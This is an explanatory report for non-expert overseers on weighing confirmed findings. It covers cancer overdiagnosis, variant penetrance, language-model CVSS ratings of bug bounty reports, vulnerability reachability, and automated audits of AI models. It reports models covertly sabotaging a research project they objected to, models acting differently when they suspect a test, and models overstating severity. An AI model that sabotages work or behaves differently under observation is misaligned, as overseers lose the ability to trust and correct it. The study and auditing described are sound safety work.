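Overdiagnosed cancers also raise sensitivity, because they add equally to the numerator and denominator. If the 76 extra cancers diagnosed with AI support had all been harmless, and no interval cancers had been prevented, sensitivity would still have risen to 338 / (338 + 93), or 78.4%. More than two-thirds of the improvement could therefore have occurred without any woman benefiting.

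By the end of the two years, doctors had diagnosed about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the AI group started with so much more cancer. Most of the 65 extra cancers must therefore be ones that would have appeared later or never, and two years is too short to tell how many are of each kind. Later screening rounds could help, because if the extra cancers were early detections, doctors should find fewer in the AI group next time, provided both groups then have the same kind of screening. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, already describes the results as suggesting "a genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis". That may prove right, but the types and stages of the cancers aren't enough to establish it.

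### Genetic variants that may never cause disease

A DNA test can reveal a disease-causing variant in someone who has no symptoms. The share of carriers who develop the disease is called the variant's penetrance. Public databases classify more than 100,000 variants as disease-causing, but Wright, West and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Pathogenicity, Penetrance, and Expressivity of Putative Disease-Causing Variants*, warn that the penetrance of many rare ones is uncertain and perhaps overestimated. Researchers usually discovered these variants in patients and their families, who may have other genes or habits that make the disease more likely. *Incomplete Penetrance and Variable Expressivity* gives the example of variants in two genes that cause an inherited form of diabetes. Carriers whose doctors did not suspect the disease before testing develop diabetes much later or not at all.

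Even checking that a person really has a rare variant is hard. Wright and colleagues examined data from 379,768 people whose DNA had been read with a microarray, a cheap chip that tests for a fixed list of variants. The researchers classed the results as high quality for only 1,244 (27%) of the 4,585 rare variants that seemed medically important. A healthy person with a worrying chip result should have it confirmed by another method before asking what it means.

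For a confirmed variant, researchers can estimate penetrance by comparing how common it is among patients and in the general population:

P(disease | variant) = P(disease) × P(variant | disease) / P(variant).

Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle, affects about one person in 543. Suppose a certain variant is found in one in 1,000 patients with the disease and one in 100,000 people in the general population. The variant is 100 times as common among patients, but its penetrance, the share of carriers who have the disease, is only 100/543, or about 18%.

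*The penetrance of rare variants in cardiomyopathy-associated genes* used this approach with 10,400 patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, 2,564 patients with dilated cardiomyopathy (an enlarged, weak heart), and a reference population of 293,226. By late adulthood, 23% of people with a rare "pathogenic" variant for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy had developed the disease, compared with 7% of those with a "likely pathogenic" variant. For dilated cardiomyopathy, the figures were 35% and 10%. "Likely" refers to how confident geneticists are that the variant can cause the disease, but a patient could easily think it means they are likely to develop it.

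These risks are still many times higher than average, and this kind of heart disease can kill without warning, so regular heart examinations may be worthwhile for carriers. For hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, the risk was higher for male carriers than for female carriers, and higher for variants that completely disable a gene than for others. A genetic counsellor can adjust the average risk for these differences and for family history. Without that adjustment, telling a healthy carrier of a "likely pathogenic" variant to expect hypertrophic cardiomyopathy would be wrong about 93 times in 100.

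## How far to trust a severity rating that comes with the finding

Many findings come with a severity rating from whoever found the problem. Claude rates the problems it reports, and people who report flaws for money usually propose a score. The finder may know the problem better than anyone else, but may also have habits or interests that make the rating too high or too low. An overseer who can't rate the problem can still find out whether the finder's ratings tend to be too high or too low, by how much, and what evidence supports this one.

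### Eight models and 240 bug bounty reports

Companies with bug bounty programmes pay outsiders who report flaws in their software, and typically pay more for severe ones. Feng and colleagues took 240 such reports from Huntr, a bounty platform for AI software. The company and the reporter had agreed on all eight CVSS answers for each report. The researchers gave the full reports to eight language models and asked for a score. They varied the prompts by adding a worked example, instructions to reason step by step, or both, which made 30 combinations of model and prompt.

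The best combinations gave the right severity level for 119 of the 240 reports (49.58%). Answering "medium" every time would have been right for 94 (39.17%), and a simple program that counts words was right for 42.92%. With so few reports, each percentage has a margin of error of about six points, so the best language models were barely ahead of the word counter. Training small models on about 4,000 other reports raised the top result to 56.25%, but that figure is inflated because the researchers used the same 240 reports to choose the training settings.

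Most of the errors were overestimates. In every combination, the model scored at least 45% of the reports above the agreed value, and in the worst, 91%. The share scored too low ranged from 7% to 48%, so in at least one combination overestimates and underestimates must have been nearly equal. These figures include small differences. Errors of two levels or more, such as rating a low-severity flaw as high, made up between 5% and 42% of the answers.

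The models rarely used the low label, and none used it more than ten times. The set contained 25 low-severity reports, but when the prompt included a worked example, no model rated more than one of them low. An overseer can't correct these ratings by subtracting a point from each, as they could if every score were one point too high, because the models put low flaws in the same categories as medium and high ones.

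The agreed scores are an imperfect standard, because the reporters who helped negotiate them had a financial interest in high ones. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the main US catalogue of software flaws, also rated four of the reports that the researchers studied closely, and it disagreed with Huntr on three. In one case the scores were 3.5 and 8.1. Experts in Wunder's study often disagreed even with their own earlier ratings. Nobody has measured how often independent experts would agree on these 240 reports, so the 49.58% does not show how much worse the models are than people. If the agreed scores are generally too high, the models exaggerated by more than the study suggests.

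### Three misreadings that raise a score

To find out why the scores were too high, Feng's team read the models' reasoning on a few reports and found three recurring confusions.

The models treated possible harm as actual harm. One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files, and mentioned that the attacker could use this to plant a login key. The agreed rating for confidentiality was "none", because the flaw disclosed no data. Every model that produced a usable rating rated it "high".

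The eight models also treated severe harm as if it necessarily crossed a security boundary. The CVSS metric Scope records whether harm crosses such a boundary. The CVSS specification gives the example of a flaw in Microsoft Word that lets an attacker compromise all the system files on a computer. Scope is unchanged because Word and those files come under the same authority, but all eight models said it had changed.

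Finally, they filled gaps with the worst plausible case. They often remarked that a report was incomplete and then gave it a higher score.

The CVSS formula shows how much these confusions can add to a severity score. Suppose a flaw in a software library lets an attacker overwrite important files without special difficulty, and the attacker needs neither an account nor a user's help. Suppose also that the report doesn't include whether programs pass data from the internet to the library.

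| What the rater assumes | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker needs local access and can only overwrite files | 6.2 | Medium |
| The attacker can also do this over the network | 7.5 | High |
| Overwriting files also lets the attacker read secret data | 9.1 | Critical |
| The damage also crosses a security boundary | 10.0 | Critical |

Some of these steps may be reasonable. FIRST's user guide tells raters to assume a reasonable worst case for library code, which supports the second line of the table. An attacker who can plant a login key may well then be able to read files, so a careful expert might want to know about that path even though nobody has demonstrated it. The explanation has much less support than the upward trend because it comes from a handful of reports, and the researchers did not count how often each confusion occurred across all 240.

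### Whether newer models do better

The main test used models that are old by late 2026, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The newest, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025. The more capable of these models did not do much better than the others, and DeepSeek-R1 never exceeded 45.42%. Feng and colleagues therefore argue that the problem lies largely in the reports. That is plausible, but the evidence doesn't cover models released in the nearly two years since DeepSeek-R1. The team plans to test newer models systematically once it has funding.

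So far, the team has tried two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, on four reports. Opus had a calculator and the CVSS specification, and it made none of the older models' arithmetic mistakes. But it still reasoned from one harm to another that the reporter had not claimed. One report showed that someone could change a user's e-mail address without entering the account's password. Opus reasoned that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, and scored the flaw 6.1. After another copy of Opus rewrote the report to separate observed effects from claimed ones, Opus lowered its score to 4.2.

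The NVD had scored this flaw 3.5 and Huntr had scored it 8.1, so Opus's first answer was much too high if the NVD is right and too low if Huntr is. The wording also mattered a great deal. The score was 2.4 with an earlier rewrite, which stated outright that the reporter did not claim an account takeover.

Other evidence shows that current systems can give low ratings. The scanner that reported flaws to curl in November rated nearly all of them low, although most were just bugs. The outside firms have also agreed with most of Claude's ratings on Anthropic's ledger, but Garrity found a much larger gap between Claude's ratings and the maintainers'. Claude rates flaws after examining the source code and often after running an attack, whereas Feng's models had only the report, so the 49.58% shouldn't be used as an estimate of Claude's accuracy.

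Public records can't show whether severity ratings are exaggerated either. Bai and colleagues found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026 and that a growing share were rated high or critical. AI systems may be finding more serious flaws, raters may be exaggerating more, or both.

### Why another study reports 79%

In *From Description to Score* (2026), Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues report seemingly much better results. They gave six models short descriptions of more than 31,000 flaws from a public catalogue and asked for each of the eight CVSS answers separately. GPT-5 did best, with 78.99% of its answers correct, compared with 57.40% for always choosing the most common answer.

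That percentage counts individual answers, not severity levels. If GPT-5's errors on the eight questions were independent, it would get all eight right for only about 15% of flaws. The true share is probably higher, since mistakes tend to occur together. A severity level can also be right when an answer behind it is wrong. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) reports that most flaws with the right level but at least one wrong answer have only one wrong answer.

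GPT-5's advantage also depended heavily on the question. It rated the damage to availability correctly for 68% of flaws, while always choosing the most common answer would have been right for 40%. For attack complexity, GPT-5 was barely more accurate than a fixed guess, at 84.66% compared with 83.85%.

The descriptions in the catalogue are brief and tidy, and people usually write them after someone has confirmed the flaw. An overseer more often gets a long report written before confirmation. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities*, measured the effect of this difference on a small language model trained on tidy descriptions. Its average error was 0.89 points on those descriptions and 1.31 points on early reports, an increase of 47%. Some of the increase comes from testing the model on text unlike its training data. A system the researchers designed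 for early reports, which discards irrelevant sentences before scoring, had an average error of 0.72 points.

The models in Jafarikhah's study often made the same mistakes, which may be the most useful result for an overseer. All six were wrong about availability for the same 28.7% of flaws. The best available statistical method for combining their answers raised average accuracy only from 78.55% to 79.54%. Asking a second AI system to confirm a rating is much less informative than asking an independent person, because the two systems may make the same error.

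### Ratings that come with reasons

Some newer tools give evidence for each part of a rating that a person can check. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (Pan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from a small open model. For every CVSS question, the tool lists clues from the report, explains what they imply and then answers. It also looks up what the affected software is for. One report described only a program changing folder permissions during synchronisation, which could have been a local or a network problem. The program was Nextcloud's desktop client, which synchronises files with a server, so the right answer was "network".

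Eight security practitioners then used the tool's answers and evidence to rate 40 flaws, making 320 judgements. The tool had given the official answer in 284 cases, and the practitioners found its evidence useful in nearly all of them. In the other 36, they chose the official answer 12 times. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that the evidence is unlikely to mislead people. But the practitioners left the remaining 24 cases uncorrected, and no comparison group rated the flaws without seeing the tool's answers. In 18 of those 24 cases, though, the public information was too limited to determine an answer or the official answer may have been wrong.

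When the tool was wrong, the practitioners still rated its evidence as factually accurate, but less relevant and less complete. The tool had usually either described the flaw correctly but misapplied the CVSS criteria, or quoted something too general to support its answer. Checking whether the evidence would be just as true if a lower rating were correct is therefore more useful than only confirming that a quotation appears in the report. For example, "This program connects to the internet" doesn't show that a flaw can be exploited remotely, because it is also true of many programs whose flaws an attacker can exploit only from the same machine.

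The evidence needed to settle a severity rating is sometimes elsewhere in the codebase, outside both the report and the faulty code. *CoSA* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an error in libsixel, an image library. The faulty function decodes GIF images held in memory, and nothing in it shows where they come from. Another part of the library can fetch images from the internet, which supports rating the flaw as a network attack. Jiang's team built a system that searches the whole codebase for such connections, and it was 14.4% more accurate than the best alternative they tested. An overseer can ask what the finder examined before choosing each rating. If the finder examined only the function with the bug, the ratings for attack vector and privileges are partly guesses.

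### What economists learned from mechanics and dentists

People paid to diagnose problems were exaggerating them long before AI. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni described goods with "credence qualities", which buyers cannot judge even after using them. Economists now call these credence goods. For example, a patient who has recovered from an appendix operation feels the same whether or not the appendix was diseased. Similarly, once a company has fixed a software flaw, nobody can observe whether attackers would have used it.

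*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer, 2006) sets out the main theory. A customer has either a minor or a major problem, and only the seller can tell which. A major treatment fixes either problem, but a minor one fixes only the minor problem. The seller can provide more than the customer needs (overtreatment), too little (undertreatment), or the minor treatment at the price of the major one (overcharging).

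Let the two treatments cost the seller c₁ and c₂, and let their prices be p₁ and p₂. If customers can see which treatment they got, but not which they needed, the seller earns more by recommending whichever has the larger margin. Honest advice pays equally well only if

p₁ − c₁ = p₂ − c₂.

Suppose a minor repair costs a garage 40 euros and a major one costs 200. If the garage charges 90 and 250 euros, it earns 50 either way. If it charges 350 for the major repair, it earns an extra 100 every time it recommends one, whether or not the customer needs it. When customers can't see which repair they got, but the garage is liable if the problem remains, the solution in the model is a single price for both. These results assume that customers are similar and stay with the garage that made the diagnosis.

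For a field experiment reported in *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services* (2012), Henry Schneider took a test car with known defects to repair garages. He presented himself on some visits as a likely repeat customer and on others as someone about to move away. Mechanics often recommended unnecessary repairs and often failed to mention real defects. The prospect of repeat business lowered the diagnosis fee but didn't noticeably improve the advice.

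In *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020), Felix Gottschalk, Wanda Mimra and Christian Waibel sent one patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Zurich. In 28% of the visits, the dentist recommended treatment anyway. Dentists with spare capacity did so more often, which suggests that money played a part. The rate didn't fall significantly when the patient signalled that he had read up on his condition. Sounding knowledgeable may likewise not help an overseer get more honest severity ratings from an AI.

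Neither experiment can fully separate dishonesty from error. A dentist may sincerely believe in filling early cavities, and a mechanic who misses a defect loses the chance to repair it. Changing how people are paid would help with dishonesty but not with sincere mistakes.

### Where the comparison holds, and where it fails

The theory fits bug bounties well. Writing "critical" takes no more work than writing "medium", so any extra payment for the higher label is pure profit, and inflating the rating resembles overcharging. Paying one price for every real flaw would remove the reason to exaggerate, but it would also reward people for submitting many trivial ones. The incentives are the same when a person uses AI to write the report, because the person collects the money.

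Bounties explain exaggerated severity less well when an AI system reports directly to a project that pays nothing. Curl offered no bounty for the scanner's reports, yet they presented ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities. Misreadings like those in Feng's study can produce exaggeration without any motive. The organisation behind a scanner may still benefit from high ratings, because a long list of severe flaws is good publicity, while overloaded maintainers have an interest in lower ones. Those interests are reasons to check both sides' ratings, but they don't show that either side is distorting them.

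An AI finder is also much easier to test than a mechanic. Schneider had to drive a car from garage to garage, and could infer little about one garage from the result at another. An overseer can have the same model rate hundreds of flaws whose severity independent experts have already settled, and repeat the test whenever the model changes. The flaws should be recent or unpublished. Jafarikhah and colleagues found that including a flaw's catalogue number in the prompt greatly improved the ratings, because the models recalled the published answers instead of working them out.

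### Separating what happened from what might

An overseer who asks for the eight CVSS answers can also ask for the evidence behind each one. Feng's team designed a report form that goes further. It records where the attacker has to be, what conditions must hold, what the attack lets the attacker do, and what the test showed. The reporter's claims about further consequences go in a separate field that doesn't count towards the score. Another field lists what the report doesn't establish.

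For the e-mail flaw, the observed effect is a changed address, and account takeover is a possible consequence. The list of unknowns might include whether the site sends password resets to the new address without another check. A non-expert could ask the company about this, and the answer would show whether a takeover is realistic.

But the rating should reflect what the attacker gains the ability to do, not just the observed effect. People who demonstrate that they can run commands on another computer usually choose a harmless one, such as a ten-second pause, even though the ability to run commands can be disastrous. In one of the four reports, the demonstration created a file but did not show that the attacker could overwrite existing ones. Haiku scored the flaw 4.0 based only on the created file, while Opus scored the same rewritten report 7.5. Experts can also disagree about how far an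 attacker's abilities extend, and it helps to have both descriptions in front of them when they do.

The form doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. Feng and colleagues point out that it gives a reporter who earns more for severe flaws a specific place to overstate them. The overseer should therefore also get a rating from someone who didn't find the flaw, won't have to fix it and is paid the same whatever the rating. That person should see the evidence but not the original rating, which might influence the new one. If the only second opinion available is from another AI system, disagreement is a good reason to involve an expert, but agreement is weak reassurance.

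### Correcting for a finder's record

Past ratings that have been independently checked show how much to adjust new ones. In May, Anthropic used the share of Claude's high and critical ratings that reviewers had confirmed to estimate how many would be confirmed in total. The same method works for each severity level separately. Going by the outside firms' verdicts on the ledger, about 11 of 20 new critical ratings from Claude would stay critical, seven would become high, and one or two would drop lower.

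An overseer can keep a similar record for any finder. Thirty checks are enough for a rough estimate. If 18 of 30 high ratings prove correct, the finder's long-run accuracy on high ratings is probably between 42% and 75%. The overseer should choose the findings to check at random and include low ratings, because checking only high ratings would miss dangerous flaws that the finder dismissed. The overseer should start a new record when the model changes version, or when the finder's owner starts paying it or its users by severity.

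The correction may also fail on an unusual project. Of the 44 curl reports that the scanner rated low, the maintainers accepted only four as vulnerabilities, far fewer than Anthropic's figures for other software would have suggested. Even an accurate correction applies to a batch of findings rather than to any one of them. Knowing that 11 of 20 critical ratings are probably correct helps a manager decide how many experts to hire, but someone still has to work out which ones are correct.

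## Working out how widely the problem applies

A confirmed finding shows that a problem occurred in one case, such as one copy of a program that crashed or one conversation in which an AI model misbehaved. How widely the problem applies depends on the population being considered, perhaps every machine that runs the program or every conversation the model has in a month, and on the share of that population the problem can affect.

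Suppose a hospital group has 400 computers with a flawed library. Of these, 250 have an affected version, 90 of the 250 have a program that uses the flawed function, and six of the 90 accept connections from the internet. Someone could truthfully give the scope as 400 machines or as six. A scanner can produce the 400 by comparing names and version numbers. Each narrower count takes more work and can be wrong.

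### Which versions contain the flaw

To list the affected versions, an analyst finds the change that introduced the flaw and the change that fixed it, then includes every release in between. In *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification* (2025), Chen, Liu and colleagues did this by hand for 1,128 flaws in nine projects, including curl and the Linux kernel. Each flaw took about half an hour. Two experienced annotators worked independently and at first disagreed about 11.9% of the flaws. The average curl flaw was present in 68 releases.

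The team then tried 12 automated tools on the same flaws. The best tool identified exactly the right set of vulnerable releases for 44.9% of them. For nearly a third, it missed at least one vulnerable release, so a user who relied on it could have kept a vulnerable copy. Public databases are also often incomplete or wrong about which versions are affected. Tracing code back can also make the list too long. An analyst who counted the FFmpeg mistake from its first appearance would include seven years of releases in which it was harmless.

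A system can run an affected version of some software and still not be vulnerable. A 2026 flaw in Next.js, a popular toolkit for building websites, can let an outsider run code on the server. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-75604*, it applies to a long range of versions, but only on servers that run Windows. A company whose servers all run Linux can rule the flaw out without understanding how it works.

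### Whether the flawed code ever runs

A program can include a library without ever using the part with the flaw. Reachability tools look for such cases by mapping which functions call which, then following the calls from the points where the program starts. In *CAPE*, Podder, Koscinski and Ray (2026) applied this method to 6,138 scanner alerts in 30 open-source projects and found no path to the flawed code for 43.3% of them. The share was 53% in JavaScript and TypeScript projects and 27% in Python ones. Some alerts were about parts that nobody had installed. One project's online inventory listed 23 variants of a component, one for each type of computer, but a real installation contained only one of them.

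Other estimates vary widely, partly because they count different things. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) reports that a simpler check, which looked only at whether the flawed functions had ended up in the finished program, removed an average of 74.4% of alerts across 12 programs written in Go. An analysis by Mir and colleagues, cited in *Software Supply Chain Smells* (2026), found a path to vulnerable code in fewer than 1% of packages in Maven, a large collection of Java software. That figure is a share of packages, not alerts, so it isn't comparable with the other two.

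A verdict of "not reachable" means that no path exists, so a single run can refute it. A low severity rating has the same weakness. In *When Static Reachability Says No*, Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026) tested such reachability verdicts by running two Python programs and recording which functions executed. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, the call map showed no path to 123 of the 134 functions, but 113 of those 123 ran, 86 of them during the project's own routine test script. In the other program, 19 of 24 supposedly unreachable functions ran. The map had omitted indirect calls, and each omission cut off everything beyond it. Adding four missing links to the map made 50 of asciinema's functions reachable.

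The researchers chose these programs because the tool's map differed from one that people had drawn by hand, so the error rates don't apply to Python programs in general. But the five security warnings in asciinema with a "not reachable" verdict were all in functions that ran.

"Reachable" verdicts can also mislead. *VEX-Bench* (2026) points out that a path on the map may depend on conditions that are never all true at once, so an attacker can't trigger the flaw. An overseer who gets either verdict can ask whether anyone has run the program normally and recorded what executed. If the flawed function ran, it is reachable. If it didn't, that supports an "unreachable" verdict, and the support is stronger the closer the run was to ordinary use.

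### Who can get at it

Exposure means that an outsider can contact the vulnerable system, usually over the internet. In June 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, directed federal agencies to set patching priorities by exposure, known exploitation, how far attackers can automate the attack, and how much control the attack gives them. Tenable calculated that taking a system off the public internet would move 76.7% of published flaws from the directive's urgent deadlines to its deferral tier. Tenable has an interest in this result because it sells tools for finding exposed systems, and the figure describes the directive's rules rather than measured attacks. Employees can still reach an internal system, as can an attacker who has already broken into something else on the network.

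### How many flaws attackers use

Most published flaws have no record of anyone exploiting them. Two public resources help identify the rest. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, started in 2021, lists flaws that attackers have already used. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a published flaw in the next 30 days.

EPSS is a statistical model trained on past exploitation and on signs such as published attack code. Version 5, which its makers scheduled for 15 June 2026, scores more than 318,000 flaws. Empirical Security, which trains the model, tested it and reported the results in *EPSS V5 Is Here*. Version 5 got 0.633, compared with 0.514 for version 4, on a measure that rewards ranking exploited flaws above the others, where 1 is perfect and guessing gets about 0.025.

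EPSS probabilities look small even for flaws that rank high. In an example from Podder and colleagues, a flaw in a web development tool scores 2.3%, which is higher than about 80% of all flaws. If the scores are well calibrated, attackers will exploit about 23 of every 1,000 flaws with that score within a month. The score covers exploitation anywhere, so the chance for a particular company could be far higher or lower. An unpublished finding has no EPSS score.

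The share of published flaws that attackers ever exploit is uncertain, because it depends on who is counting and for how long:

| What was counted | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Entries in CISA's catalogue from June 2024 to June 2025 (182), against a year's published flaws | 0.4% |
| Flaws with 2025 identifiers that VulnCheck knew to be exploited by the end of 2025 (about 422), against 48,185 published that year | 0.9% |
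| Flaws newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2026 (495, also VulnCheck), against those published in the same six months | 1.4% |
| Flaws with exploitation activity in a typical month in early 2025 (about 12,000, from EPSS data), against all published flaws | At least 4% |

The counts come from MITRE, a US research organisation; VulnCheck (2026); Garrity (2026), *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*; and Jacobs (2025), *Introducing EPSS Version 4*. The last share is a minimum because it divides by the 318,000 flaws published by mid-2026, and there were fewer in early 2025. It is much higher than the others because it covers flaws of every age and any activity that sensors pick up, which may include failed attempts. The VulnCheck figure for 2025 will rise, since exploitation can begin years after publication. A low single-digit percentage is about as precise as these data allow.

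The 1.4% is down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023, but attackers have not become less active. In the first half of 2026, newly exploited flaws rose by 10% over the previous six months, while published flaws rose by 45%. An overseer who saw only the percentage could easily think that fewer flaws were being exploited.

A flaw's absence from CISA's catalogue is only weak evidence that attackers aren't using it. VulnCheck runs real vulnerable machines as decoys. In those six months, attackers used 61 newly exploited flaws against the decoys, and the catalogue included 12 of them. A public score can also come too late to warn anyone, because for 23% of the 495 flaws there was evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication.

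So far, attackers have exploited flaws found by AI at about the same rate as other flaws. Garrity matched 1,061 AI-found flaws against VulnCheck's data and found that attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%). With so few cases, the underlying rate could be from about 0.8% to 2.2%. Of the 23,019 findings Anthropic had announced in May, he traced 126 to published vulnerability records, and attackers had exploited one of those. However, most of the 23,019 findings were still unpublished, and many of the published ones were only weeks old.

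### What an automated audit of an AI model shows

No version list or call map shows where an AI model will behave in a particular way, so auditors have to provoke the behaviour and watch. Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, does this with an auditor model, a target model and a judge model. The auditor starts from a "seed", a short description of a situation to explore. It invents a user, writes the target's instructions, and holds a conversation of up to 30 turns, simulating any tools the target tries to use. If the target resists, the auditor can go back a few turns and try something else. The judge then reads the transcript. In the current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the judge scores it from 1 to 10 on each of 38 dimensions, such as flattery or concerning actions, and cites the messages that support each score.

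A transcript in which the target deceives its user shows that the model can behave this way under the conditions of that conversation. Someone should still read the transcript, because the judge may have misinterpreted it.

Petri is designed for exploring, while a companion tool, Bloom, measures how often a chosen behaviour appears. Bloom generates many scenarios from a description of the behaviour, runs them all, and reports the share that a judge model scores 7 or higher. To check the judge, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, rated 40 transcripts by hand and compared their ratings with 11 judge models' scores. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the human ratings, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, where 1 means that both rank the transcripts in the same order. The next best model had a correlation of 0.75.

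That is close agreement, but it doesn't validate the reported rates. A judge that added two points to every score would rank the transcripts in the same order but push many more of them over the threshold of 7. The team found that Opus and people agreed most consistently about very low and very high scores, which makes a large error of that kind less likely. The 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, or three or four each, so an overseer who cares about one behaviour needs to check the judge again on that behaviour. Another reason to check again is that, as the UK government's AISI notes, judge models tend to favour outputs from their own model family and can prefer longer ones.

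The choice of auditor, the model that runs the conversations, matters at least as much. Gupta's team instructed some models to show odd habits and measured how clearly Bloom distinguished them from ordinary copies. For one habit, the two groups differed by about six points with some auditors and one point with GPT-5.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) rewrote the seeds and added a filter for unrealistic messages, which cut the rate at which Claude models voiced such suspicions by a median of 47%. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, and announced an add-on called Dish. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, the add-on gives the target the instructions and tools it would have in real use, so the target's behaviour should be closer to what users see.

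### What a run of clean trials proves

If an audit finds no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the model's failure rate, p, is about 3/n. This follows from taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, since ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 140,000 |
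| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The 3/n rule gives 15% for 20 trials, slightly above the exact 14%. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses would get through 300 trials without a failure 97% of the time, so a clean audit of that size is little evidence that rare problems are absent.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran one scenario 20 times with each of 12 models to see whether the models would secretly sabotage a research project they objected to. Ten of the models never did. With no sabotage in those 200 runs, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/200, or 1.5%, but this limit applies only to the average across the ten, since each model was run only 20 times. The result would be about as likely if one model had a rate of nearly 14% and the other nine had a rate of zero as it would be if all ten had a rate of 1.5%.

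The trials also have to be independent. Petri 2.0 produced 1,086 scores for each model, but they came from three judges each scoring the same 362 transcripts, which were generated from 181 seeds. Gupta and colleagues found that many scenarios either provoke a behaviour nearly every time or almost never do, so repeating one adds little information about the others. If 300 clean trials consist of 60 scenarios run five times each, it is safer to use n = 60, which raises the bound from 1% to 5%.

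### Why a provocative test set can't give the rate in use

One model in that study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, covertly sabotaged the project in 11 of 20 runs. Over many more runs of the same scenario, its rate would probably be between 34% and 74%. Its rate in ordinary use could be thousands of times lower, because Lynch's team had searched for situations that produce failures and had adjusted this scenario while testing it on Gemini.

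Let rₛ be the failure rate in situation s, and wₛ the share of real uses in which that situation arises. Then

rate in use = Σ wₛrₛ, summed over all situations.

An audit can estimate each rₛ, the failure rate in a given situation, but the overall rate it reports also depends on how often its designers include each situation in the test. Suppose a model fails half the time when someone overrules its objections and never fails otherwise. If 60 of 100 test scenarios include an overruled objection, the audit finds a failure rate of 30%. With 10 such scenarios, it would find 5%. If an objection is overruled in one real session in 10,000, the same model's failure rate in use is 0.005%.

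The audit's rate isn't a safe upper limit either, because the designers may have left out a situation that is common in practice. Lynch and colleagues warn that low rates for the other models might mean only that nobody had found the right version of the scenario for them. Anthropic calls the mix of seeds behind Petri's absolute scores "largely arbitrary" and uses the scores mainly to compare models. Geneticists made a related mistake when they used families that already had a disease to estimate a variant's penetrance, the share of carriers who develop the disease.

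Estimating how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use requires a sample of that use. A company could draw 300 of its own sessions at random, with suitable privacy protection, and have people check them for the behaviour. If they find no cases, the 1% bound applies to that company's use during that period, provided they would have recognised a case.

### What the people on the spot know

A security specialist or an AI auditor usually cannot find out wₛ for a particular organisation, but the people who run the service may know that their chatbot mostly answers questions about opening hours, or that a third of its users are in distress. A manager who reads about a troubling scenario can often judge whether anything like it happens at work, and can count cases in the logs if unsure.

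The same is true of software. Under *BOD 26-04*, CISA answers three of the directive's four questions for every published flaw, but each agency has to establish whether its own systems are exposed. Local knowledge helps here, as it does in adjusting a severity score for its environment, especially knowledge of where a program is installed, who uses it and what data it holds. In the hospital group, a ward manager could point out that two of the six exposed machines hold patient records and the other four show the canteen menu, but couldn't have worked out which 90 machines use the flawed function.

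An organisation can run software without its staff knowing, because software often arrives inside other products under names the buyer never sees. In September 2026, Empirical Security titled its note on one critical flaw "The 9.8 Nobody Knows They Are Running". CISA's directive therefore requires agencies to identify and tag every publicly exposed system they manage, instead of relying on what staff remember. A non-expert can organise that inventory before any finding arrives and reuse it for later flaws.

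## Choosing what to do about a confirmed problem

Suppose the hospital group has confirmed the library flaw, agrees with its severity rating and knows which machines it affects. The group can patch them tonight or during next month's maintenance, watch for signs of attack, accept the risk until the machines are due for replacement, or find out more before deciding. Knowing everything about the flaw would not settle the choice, because each response has its own drawbacks and risks. In its guide to prioritising vulnerabilities, CISA (2022) counts a fix as difficult if it needs exceptional downtime, leaves the system working below an acceptable level, or may conflict with regulations.

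### Comparing expected losses

One way to choose is to estimate the average loss that each response would lead to:

expected loss = cost of the work + (chance that the fix causes an outage × loss from the outage) + (chance of an attack before the fix × loss from the attack).

The figures in this example are invented. Patching a hospital's machine tonight costs €3,000 in overtime and has a 5% chance of causing an outage. Testing the patch for a month first lowers the cost to €1,000 and the chance of an outage to 1%. Leaving the machine alone costs nothing unless someone attacks it in the year before the hospital replaces it.

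| Machine | Chance of attack per month | Loss from an attack | Loss from an outage | Patch tonight | Patch in a month | Leave for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records, open to the internet | 2% | €500,000 | €100,000 | €8,000 | €12,000 | €107,600 |
| Patient records, internal network only | 0.1% | €500,000 | €100,000 | €8,000 | €2,500 | €6,000 |
| Canteen menu, open to the internet | 2% | €2,000 | €1,000 | €3,050 | €1,050 | €430 |

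All three machines have the same flaw with the same rating, but the best response is different for each. The hospital should patch the exposed records server tonight and the internal one next month, and it can leave the canteen machine alone.

The chance of an attack is the hardest number to estimate, but a rough idea is often enough. For a hospital's records server, patching in a month costs €2,000 plus €500,000 times the monthly chance of attack. That equals the €8,000 cost of patching tonight when the chance is 1.2%, so the hospital only needs to judge whether the chance is above or below 1.2%.

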